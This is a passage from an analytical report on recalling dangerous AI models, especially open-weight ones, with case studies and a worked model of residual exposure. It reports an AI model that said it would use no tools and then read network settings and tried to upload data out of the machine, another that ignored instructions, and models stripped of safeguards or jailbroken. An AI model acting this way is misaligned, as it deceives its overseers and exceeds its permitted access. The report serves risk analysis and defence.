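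Officials' stake in a system explains more of the long delays. Officials expected Robodebt to save a lot of money, and the Post Office had already used Horizon's figures to send people to prison, so admitting the faults became more embarrassing each year. Officials can still back down quickly under enough pressure. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to replace cancelled school exams, and it lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The education secretary ruled out a U-turn, then dropped the algorithm four days after the results came out. Students across the country had received their results on the same morning, could see how they had been affected and protested together, and the teachers' grades were ready to use instead.

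Robodebt's victims received their letters individually, and many assumed the mistake was their own. The Post Office told some sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. People who could sue often lacked the evidence to win, since English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. In Australia, the department could end an awkward case by cancelling the debt. SyRI's opponents avoided both difficulties by challenging the whole system.

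In 2026 Anthropic, trying to keep its product in use, won an order against the federal ban within four weeks, while Robodebt's victims waited years for a decisive case. A company with expensive lawyers and a large contract to lose will usually get to court faster than people who have each lost a few thousand dollars. If a government ever withdraws a model because it is dangerous, the first lawsuit may come from the company that sells it.

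Officials' reluctance seems to be the most important of these causes when delays last years. Lacking an inventory or a substitute can also delay an agency that wants to stop using software, as the Pentagon did, but those problems added only months. The sample is small and leans towards scandals, because governments don't hold public inquiries into software that agencies switched off in time.

### When the danger is a capability

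Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon led to wrong decisions about individuals, so the harm built up case by case. Governments could repay some of the money people lost, but they could not restore the years people spent in prison or the lives lost. A model that can help someone attack a power grid might do no harm for a year and then contribute to a disaster in one afternoon, before anyone could recall it.

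The warning signs would also differ. People who received a false debt notice knew that something was wrong, even if nobody listened to them. A dangerous capability produces no such notices, so the first evidence may be a test result that only a few specialists have seen. Officials who want to keep the model would find that result easier to dismiss than thousands of complaints.

Fear of a catastrophe could also make governments act sooner. Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky on suspicion, and the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic followed Amazon's finding within days. But both actions were against another organisation's product, so they are weak evidence that an agency would act as fast against a model it had built itself and relied on every day.

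A partial recall also helps less when the danger is a capability. If Australia had stopped 90% of Robodebt's false notices in 2016, it would have spared most of the later victims. But if the Pentagon had been removing a model that could be turned against its own networks, the last 10% of systems would have mattered much more, because an attacker might need only one of them.

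## What can be done about an open-weight model after release

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, even though it could order every unit and contractor to look for it. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such authority over the people who downloaded it and usually doesn't know who they are. Hosting sites, cloud companies and governments can help make a hazardous model harder to get and limit the damage it does, but the developer's best opportunities to limit harm come before release.

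### Why nobody can undo a release

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so it keeps running even if the developer deletes the original or goes out of business.

Releasing a safer version of a model doesn't replace the old one. On 19 June 2026, three days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the Hugging Face account The-JDdev posted an automatic copy of Z.ai's older model GLM-4.7 (*GLM-4.7*, 2026). Hugging Face wasn't tracking downloads of the copy. Even an accurate count wouldn't show who had the model, since one download could be by a student and another by a company that installs it on a thousand machines.

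Safeguards built into the weights don't solve the problem, because anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and check their results.

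People who have a copy of a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident when they train it further for a harmless purpose, and standard tests may not reveal the change. After a few months, a popular model has many modified versions, and the developer can't tell which of them share a newly discovered hazard.

Some people keep copies because they expect a takedown. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, describes a members' archive that gives extra credit to anyone preserving the only copy of a model. On 30 November, the archive's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them models that no longer refuse requests. The originals were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive had copied them before anyone tried to remove them.

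### Three earlier withdrawals

In March 2023, Meta lost control of its first LLaMA models within about a week of sharing them. Meta's takedown requests got some download pages removed, but programmers were already building on the files. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before it shared the models.

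Meta never got the copies back. In July 2023 it published a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. That left little reason to pursue people who still had the old model.

Microsoft lost control of a model even faster. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, then deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks for abusive or otherwise harmful output. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

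According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it, and they re-uploaded it to both sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had just added the model to its service and kept offering it after the withdrawal. It published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so its holders had little reason to give it up. A credible warning of serious harm might have persuaded OctoAI to drop it, but probably not everyone who had re-uploaded it.

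In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would remove models made to imitate real people. Many users had been making sexual images of women without their consent, and payment companies were pressuring the site. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. Users had organised to save the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, where they had generic names that hid their purpose.

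Civitai's takedown may have made the deleted models harder to get. A reporter found only about a tenth of them on Hugging Face, and a casual user would have struggled to find even those. The rest may have survived on private disks, but fewer people could get at them. Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice, which made the archivists' work easier. A developer with a dangerous model should take down the download page before announcing the removal.

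### What the remaining measures reach

| Measure | Whom it affects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | People who don't yet have the model | Every earlier download, and copies on sites that ignore the request |
| Ending the licence | Firms that respect licence terms, if the licence allows it | Anonymous holders, and everyone with an irrevocable licence |
| Refusal by cloud providers | People who need rented hardware | People with their own machines or a willing provider abroad |
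| Ban on commercial use | Firms within the country's jurisdiction | Criminals and foreign users |
| Warnings | Holders who see them and have a reason to act | Holders who want the hazardous feature |
| Corrected release | Holders who want the correction | The same people, and old copies that nobody maintains |
| Protecting likely targets | Anyone who attacks those targets, whichever copy they use | Targets that can't repair their systems in time |

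### Takedowns and licences

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one. It can be unclear whether the policy covers a model whose safeguards have been removed, since someone may have removed them for research or because they dislike refusals.

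Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made versions to everyone goes further. A takedown makes the least skilled attackers work harder, which is useful if there are many of them but does little against a government's hackers.

A site can look for exact copies of a banned model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. An altered copy has a different fingerprint, so moderators have to judge it from its description or test it.

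A developer often can't revoke the licence of a model it has released. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model, but they don't give Meta a right to recall it from users who comply. A developer that wanted such a right would need to put it in the licence before release, for example by requiring every holder to stop using the model within seven days of a published safety notice.

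A bank or hospital with a legal department would probably obey that notice, but an anonymous user probably wouldn't, and might never have seen the terms. For example, the archive described in *LibreAGI* lists four compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under Apache 2.0, although their original pages referred users to the base model's licence.

### Refusal by cloud providers

Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access, as OctoAI did. They can withdraw a model from all their customers at once, much as AWS withdrew Fable 5. Cloud companies also rent out machines on which customers install whatever they like, and the provider may not know which model is running. Inspecting customers' files to find out would break confidentiality promises that many customers depend on.

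Cloud companies' refusal of service works best against large models, which need expensive hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which occupy 753 gigabytes at one byte each. By Solaiman and colleagues' rule of thumb, running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, so GLM-5.3 would need roughly 900 gigabytes, or twelve Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each. A group that no cloud company would serve would need about $300,000 for processors alone. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need five processors costing about $125,000.

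An intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang could afford the hardware needed to run an open-weight model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can compress the model to fit cheaper hardware if they accept worse performance. A cloud provider in another country may also be willing to host it.

### Would a ban work?

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government should assess open and closed models alike and ban those that fail, rather than ban open models as a class. Most users get open models through Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. A banned model would then circulate illegally, and ordinary firms would find it as unattractive as other illegal goods.

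The usual objection to banning a released model is that the wrong people would keep their copies. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child abuse images without expecting every criminal to comply. The comparison with images fits better, because people can copy them as easily as weights. Laws against child abuse images haven't eliminated them, but the laws do keep them off mainstream sites and give the police grounds to act.

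MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach facilities and users abroad. He proposes cooperation with China, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass a US safety review before entering the US market. That would help more with future releases than with models already downloaded in several countries.

How much a ban achieves depends mainly on the hazard. Suppose that 1,000 companies and ten criminal groups hold the same model. If it sometimes gives wrong drug doses, the companies cause nearly all the harm, and a ban that 950 of them obeyed would prevent most of it. If the hazard is that the model can break into power grids, the threat comes from the criminal groups, and they would keep using the model after a ban while the companies that obeyed lost a useful tool.

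Existing and proposed rules don't cover copies that have already been downloaded. The European Commission could use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request a withdrawal, but the request would go to the developer, not to those who hold copies. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls might therefore slow future releases, but they wouldn't affect foreign copies of GLM-5.3.

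### Warnings and corrected versions

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere warned that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. As an exercise, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The upload failed because the test machine had no route to the internet.

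Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt went normally. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and researchers TechCrunch consulted thought it more likely a leftover from training than espionage. Cohere also competes with Alibaba. But the warning was useful whatever the cause, because a company making a million calls a day could expect up to ten such attempts if Cohere's upper limit applied to its work, and it could stop them by blocking outgoing connections.

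A warning like this works because the holder is the likely victim and so wants to act. It can work without a list of holders if enough of them read the news. Alibaba could also publish a corrected version, which careful companies would install after testing it with their own software. Others would miss the news or not know that a product they use contains the model.

If a model is dangerous because it has a skill that attackers want, a public warning can alert them to it, and they would have no reason to switch to a corrected version. The developer may still need to publish a warning so that potential victims can prepare, but it should leave out details that would help someone exploit the skill.

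### Protecting the likely targets

A government or company can also make the model less harmful by strengthening what it might attack. If programmers fix a flaw in widely used software, no copy of the model can exploit that flaw on machines with the fix. This works equally well against stolen models and imitations.

From April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone. Z.ai lets volunteers who maintain open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. After a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair and every operator has to install it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a warning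 from Britain's AI Security Institute that a shrinking lag between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

For biological weapons, the equivalent is to check orders at companies that make DNA. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from mid-2025, proposes better automatic screening of the sequences and strict checks on customers. According to the essay, this could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that help with advanced weapons research.

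### Staged access and GLM-5.3

A developer can still change its mind before it publishes the weights. With staged access, it first lets a few trusted users use the model on its own servers, then opens it to more people, and publishes the weights last.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them also grew. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests this ability, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

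Much of the outside evidence was published after the two weeks had passed. CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September, and Anthropic published one on 29 September. A month later, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

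These evaluators might have worked faster with early access and a deadline. But CAISI also did not finish assessing GLM-5.2 until 8 July, 22 days after its release. A developer that wants government testers to influence its decision should probably allow at least a month and agree beforehand which results would stop the release. Otherwise, the delay mainly gives defenders a brief head start.

### Testing altered versions

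Testing a model as released reveals little about what it will do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks before releasing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, they seemed to add a little to what people could do in biology.

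This is the right kind of test for a release that nobody can reverse, because it measures the model an attacker might end up with. It can't prove an upper limit on what the model could do, since attackers may find better training methods after release and can connect the model to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

The standard for passing is also weak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a shifting baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. If each developer only has to show that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable steps can lead to a model that nobody would have approved at the start. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable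 tests.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

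The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that relied on earlier safeguards, which a few dozen steps of training can undo.

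But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. The models tested were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge for itself. The tests used questions related to biological weapons as a stand-in for the ability to make one. The mid-2025 essay's guess was that filtering virology data or robustly unlearning it might make the risk two or three times lower, mainly by making open models more annoying for terrorists to use.

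Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can leave specialised virology papers out of a programming assistant's training data without customers noticing, but finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 also gained much of its skill through training on practice tasks, so removing hacking manuals from its training data would probably not have been enough.

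### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. While building the model, the developer simulates attempts to retrain it and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that fairly small changes to the attacks could defeat both methods.

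That is a serious weakness for a safeguard that its developer can never update. An attacker with a downloaded copy can keep trying for years, unobserved, and needs to succeed only once to share the result. Özcan and colleagues note that some of these techniques also damage useful abilities, but consider it too early to dismiss them. A developer could reasonably add one as an extra obstacle, but it would be reckless to publish a model that was safe only if the obstacle held.

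### The case for openness

Cohere, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular could all test Chinese models without relying on the developers' cooperation. Outsiders can also study an open-weight model's internals, which helps safety research. Hosts of closed models rarely allow this.

Someone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can repair it without waiting for anyone else, unlike a customer of a hosted model. If a hospital finds that its copy misreads a certain kind of record, it can retrain the copy or stop using it for those records the same day. But local repair needs skilled staff and fixes only one copy.

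A company or government also can't switch off the holder's copy of the model. Governments lost access to Mythos in June. The Stack reports that Hugging Face, after using GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, advised other defenders to have a capable model available too. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

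The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In July, American and British government evaluators found that another leading open model, Kimi K3, achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

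This is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. The quiet may be partly because defenders prepared or because attackers are slow to adopt new tools.

Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, sells the processors needed to run them and is buying Hugging Face. The mid-2025 essay is useful partly because it acknowledges great harm on the side it favours. It estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. COVID-19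 killed around 30 million people, so an extra 0.3% chance each year of an equally deadly pandemic would give roughly that expected toll.

The author nevertheless thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of losing control of far more powerful AI. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could preserve much of the benefit by publishing small models for research and keeping the most dangerous ones on their own servers. The author also expected open release to do more harm than good once models could significantly speed up AI research or copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help.

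Users of an open-weight model hold their own copies, so nobody can switch the model off for them, and nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. No later measure can make recall possible without also making it possible to switch the model off. The case for open release is strongest when a model's faults mainly hurt the people who run it, since they have good reason to fix or delete their copies. It is much weaker when the model could help a few people do irreversible harm to strangers.

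## Comparing what a recall leaves in use

How much a dangerous model is still used after a recall depends on how many people use it, how quickly its custodians act and how many custodians never act. A worked example, using only invented numbers, can combine these factors.

Three developers each discover that their model can write working attacks on water plants' control systems, and that a simple prompt gets past its safeguards. The first model is hosted and has two million daily users, three quarters through the developer's own service and the rest through a cloud partner. The second runs on twenty government networks, five in each of four countries, and each network has 500 daily users. The third is an open-weight model with a million downloaded copies, one in ten of which has a single daily user.

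### Counting the remaining exposure

The remaining exposure is the use still possible each day, summed over the days until the last reachable copy is fixed, plus the use of copies that nobody ever reaches. The unit here is the user-day, meaning one person able to use the hazardous model for one day. As a formula,

E = Σ (uᵢ × tᵢ) + v × T,

where uᵢ is the number of people using copy i, tᵢ is the number of days until someone fixes or closes that copy, v is the number of people using copies that no one reaches, and T is the length of the period studied. Unreached copies could run for years, so the count needs a cut-off, which is 180 days here. Day 0 is the day each developer decides on the recall.

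The developer of the hosted model closes its own service one day after the recall, and its cloud partner closes its service after two days. The developer's service has 1.5 million users and the partner's has 0.5 million, so the exposure is 1.5 million × 1 plus 0.5 million × 2, or 2.5 million user-days. Without a recall it would have been 360 million user-days, so the recall leaves 0.7% of the exposure.

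**The government networks.** The developer sends a corrected version to all four governments. One installs it on its five networks after 5 days, two take 20 days and the slowest takes 60. Each government has 2,500 users, so the exposure is 2,500 × (5 + 20 + 20 + 60), or 262,500 user-days. This total is far lower than the hosted model's, but only because the governments have fewer users. It is 15% of the exposure they would have had without a recall.

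The developer of the open-weight model publishes a warning and a corrected version. Of the 100,000 people using the old version, 40,000 switch after 30 days, which makes 1.2 million user-days. The other 60,000 never switch, which adds 10.8 million over the 180-day period. The download page also stays up for 30 days and brings in 1,000 new users a day. If none of them installs the correction, they use the old version for an average of 165 days each and add 4.95 million. The total is 16.95 million user-days, about half of the 34.2 million if the page had stayed up and nobody had acted.

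The gap widens over 360 days, because the open-weight total roughly doubles to 33 million while the hosted total stays at 2.5 million.

These totals count a student doing homework the same as someone planning an attack. Suppose instead that one user in a thousand would misuse the model under every kind of ownership, and that none of these people voluntarily installs a correction. A recall of the hosted model leaves them 2,500 of 360,000 user-days, because the developer doesn't need their consent. A recall of the open-weight model leaves them 22,950 of 34,200, or 67%. All of the open-weight reduction comes from taking down the download page, since the warning and the corrected version don't affect people who want to misuse the model.

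### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose a thief has copied the hosted model's weights and sells access to 50 criminals. Over 180 days they add 9,000 user-days, which raises the total by less than half a percent. But all 50 intend harm, so the exposure from misuse rises from 2,500 to 11,500 user-days. The stolen copy does more damage to this recall than a cloud partner that takes an extra week to act, which would add 3,500.

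If the slowest government refuses to install the correction, its 2,500 people keep the hazardous model for the full 180 days, and total exposure more than doubles to 562,500. The other three governments could not offset this by working faster, because they account for only 112,500 of that total. The refusal is worse if that government wants the model for its own attacks, because then every authorised user is a source of danger.

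Finally, if the hosting site removes the open-weight model within a day, only 1,000 new people get it instead of 30,000, and the total falls from 16.95 million to about 12.2 million. That is a large reduction for a measure that takes little effort, but it assumes that latecomers don't find a copy on another site.

| Case | Remaining exposure, in user-days | Share of the exposure without a recall | Part from people who would misuse the model |
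|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2.5 million | 0.7% | 2,500 |
| Hosted model, one stolen copy | 2.51 million | 0.7% | 11,500 |
| Government networks | 262,500 | 15% | About 260 |
| Government networks, one government refuses | 562,500 | 31% | About 560, or far more if that government plans attacks |
| Open-weight model | 16.95 million | 50% | 22,950 |
| Open-weight model, page removed within a day | 12.2 million | 36% | About 18,200 |

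A user-day is a crude unit, because one attacker with enough hardware can run hundreds of copies at once, and a single successful attack on a city's water supply could do more harm than all the other use counted in the table. The measure is better for comparing two ways of recalling the same model than for predicting harm.

### What a judge of the recall would ask to see

A regulator or court needs to verify these figures from the developer, and the evidence it could ask for depends on who holds copies of the model.

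For the hosted model, the judge would want access logs showing how many requests each version answered after the shutdown, including versions that customers had fine-tuned. It would also want every cloud partner to confirm in writing when access ended, which may be later than when the partner received the request to end it. The judge could then try to reach the model from its own test accounts, in several countries and through other companies' products.

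If the developer patched the model instead of withdrawing it, the judge should test the patch at each host separately, because one host may have a filter that another has forgotten to switch on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on CAISI's own servers and cautions that results might differ on commercial hosts, especially for safeguards.

None of this would reveal a stolen copy, because a thief's server doesn't write to the developer's logs. The judge could ask who copied the weight files and when, but a skilled thief may have left no record.

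For the government networks, the equivalent is an inventory that each network's operator signs. It should list the machines that held the model, the digital fingerprint of each weights file, the date of replacement and any copies the operator passed on. It should also list backups, since restoring one after a hardware failure could bring the old model back. The signature gives one named person a reason to check. An inspector with a security clearance could then visit a few randomly chosen networks, including ones whose operators reported finding nothing.

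The inventory also defines what a percentage of removal counts. When a Pentagon official said the removal of Claude was 90% complete, the figure could have referred to systems, users or contracts. If three of the four governments have finished, 75% of networks are free of the model, but the remaining exposure depends on how long the fourth takes.

Nobody can sign an inventory of the open-weight model's copies, so the judge would have to commission a survey of mirrors and hosting services. The surveyors would search by file fingerprint for exact copies and by name and description for altered ones, and ask cloud companies whether they sell access to the model. Repeating the survey after a month would show whether copies were reappearing.

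Two surveys by separate teams can also give a rough estimate of how many mirrors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one team finds 40 mirrors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's mirrors. Its 30 mirrors are therefore probably about half of all mirrors, which suggests a total of 60, ten more than the teams found between them. This estimate is likely to be low, because well-known mirrors are easy for both teams to find.

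Even a perfect survey covers only public copies. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that an attacker running GLM-5.2 locally can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender."

### Recalling a model and recalling a capability

Even if the hosted model's recall goes perfectly, with no stolen copy and every partner closing access on time, the 2,000 people who wanted to attack water plants lose only that model. They may find another that can do the same.

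This matters much less when the hazard is a fault. If a model lies about having run safety checks, withdrawing it removes the fault, and no customer will look for a rival model that lies in the same way. But some people want a dangerous capability, and other developers are often close to having it, sometimes without intending to. Recalling the model then delays access to the capability until someone releases an equally capable model that attackers can use.

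Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, since nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

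The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. For a recall, the lag at release is more useful because it measures how long after a closed model's launch a substitute became available. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

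Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on hacking than they do overall. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had estimated the overall lag at an average of four months for the early part of the year.

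Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the time a recall could keep a capability out of use seems to have shrunk.

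Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may overstate open-weight models' abilities. None of these estimates measures the specific skill that prompted a recall, and a model that is weak overall can still be good at the task an attacker needs.

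### GLM-5.2 and the June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began on the evening of 12 June 2026. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers of its coding service the next day and published the weights under the permissive MIT licence on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Anyone could download GLM-5.2 for the last 15 of the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

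Whether GLM-5.2 was a substitute depends on what the recall was meant to stop. If the aim was to stop the specific behaviour in Amazon's report, substitutes existed before the recall began. Anthropic found that other models could reproduce that behaviour, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models.

If the suspension aimed to deny attackers the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, GLM-5.2 gave them a poor replacement. CAISI compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible steps towards a working exploit on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

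GLM-5.2 was much easier to misuse, however. It never refused to continue in ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI ran to test its safeguards. Axios reported that within days of its release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. It was also cheaper on tasks that both models always solved, where AISI put the average cost at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. For an attacker of modest ability, a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one protected by a good classifier.

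In late June, Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. This was a reasonable forecast, but it was premature. The first open-weight model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits was GLM-5.3, which arrived at the end of August, about five months after Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the newer model that the government had suspended, still had no proven open equivalent.

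### How long a recall could delay access

If an open-weight model matches a closed model L days after the closed model's launch, recalling the closed model r days after its launch can delay public access to the ability by at most L − r days. A recall is therefore far more useful when the hazard is found early. With a lag of 200 days, a recall in the first week can delay access by over six months, while a recall after 170 days can delay it by at most 30 days.

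Fable 5 had been public for three days. If the six-to-seven-month lag had held, withdrawing it permanently could have kept that level of hacking ability from the public until between early December 2026 and early January 2027. The lag was shorter on Raschka's general index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released 148 days after Fable 5's launch, scored higher than Fable 5. Axios reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted in June that his company would have an open-source rival to Fable by the end of the year.

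The delay can be much shorter if another closed model already has the same ability, because attackers can try to jailbreak that one. An order against a single developer then achieves little unless it covers the others too. The delay can also be longer if imitators learn from the closed model's answers, because withdrawing the model early stops them from collecting more. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected, but had not proved, that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

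In the worked example, the hosted recall prevents 357,500 user-days of misuse over 180 days if no substitute appears. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out on day 60 and all 2,000 would-be attackers switch to it, the recall prevents 117,500, about a third as much. If such a model was available from the start, the recall prevents none, and it may do some harm by moving attackers from a service that could monitor and ban them to private machines where nobody can. A patch that keeps them on the hosted model, where the developer can still see them, might be better.

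Those assumptions are harsh because some attackers lack the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that most hackers did not yet have the skill to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale.

A delay of a few months is valuable only if defenders use it. A recall helps them most when they keep the model that the public has lost, as some US organisations did with Mythos 5 from 26 June. They also have to get their fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.
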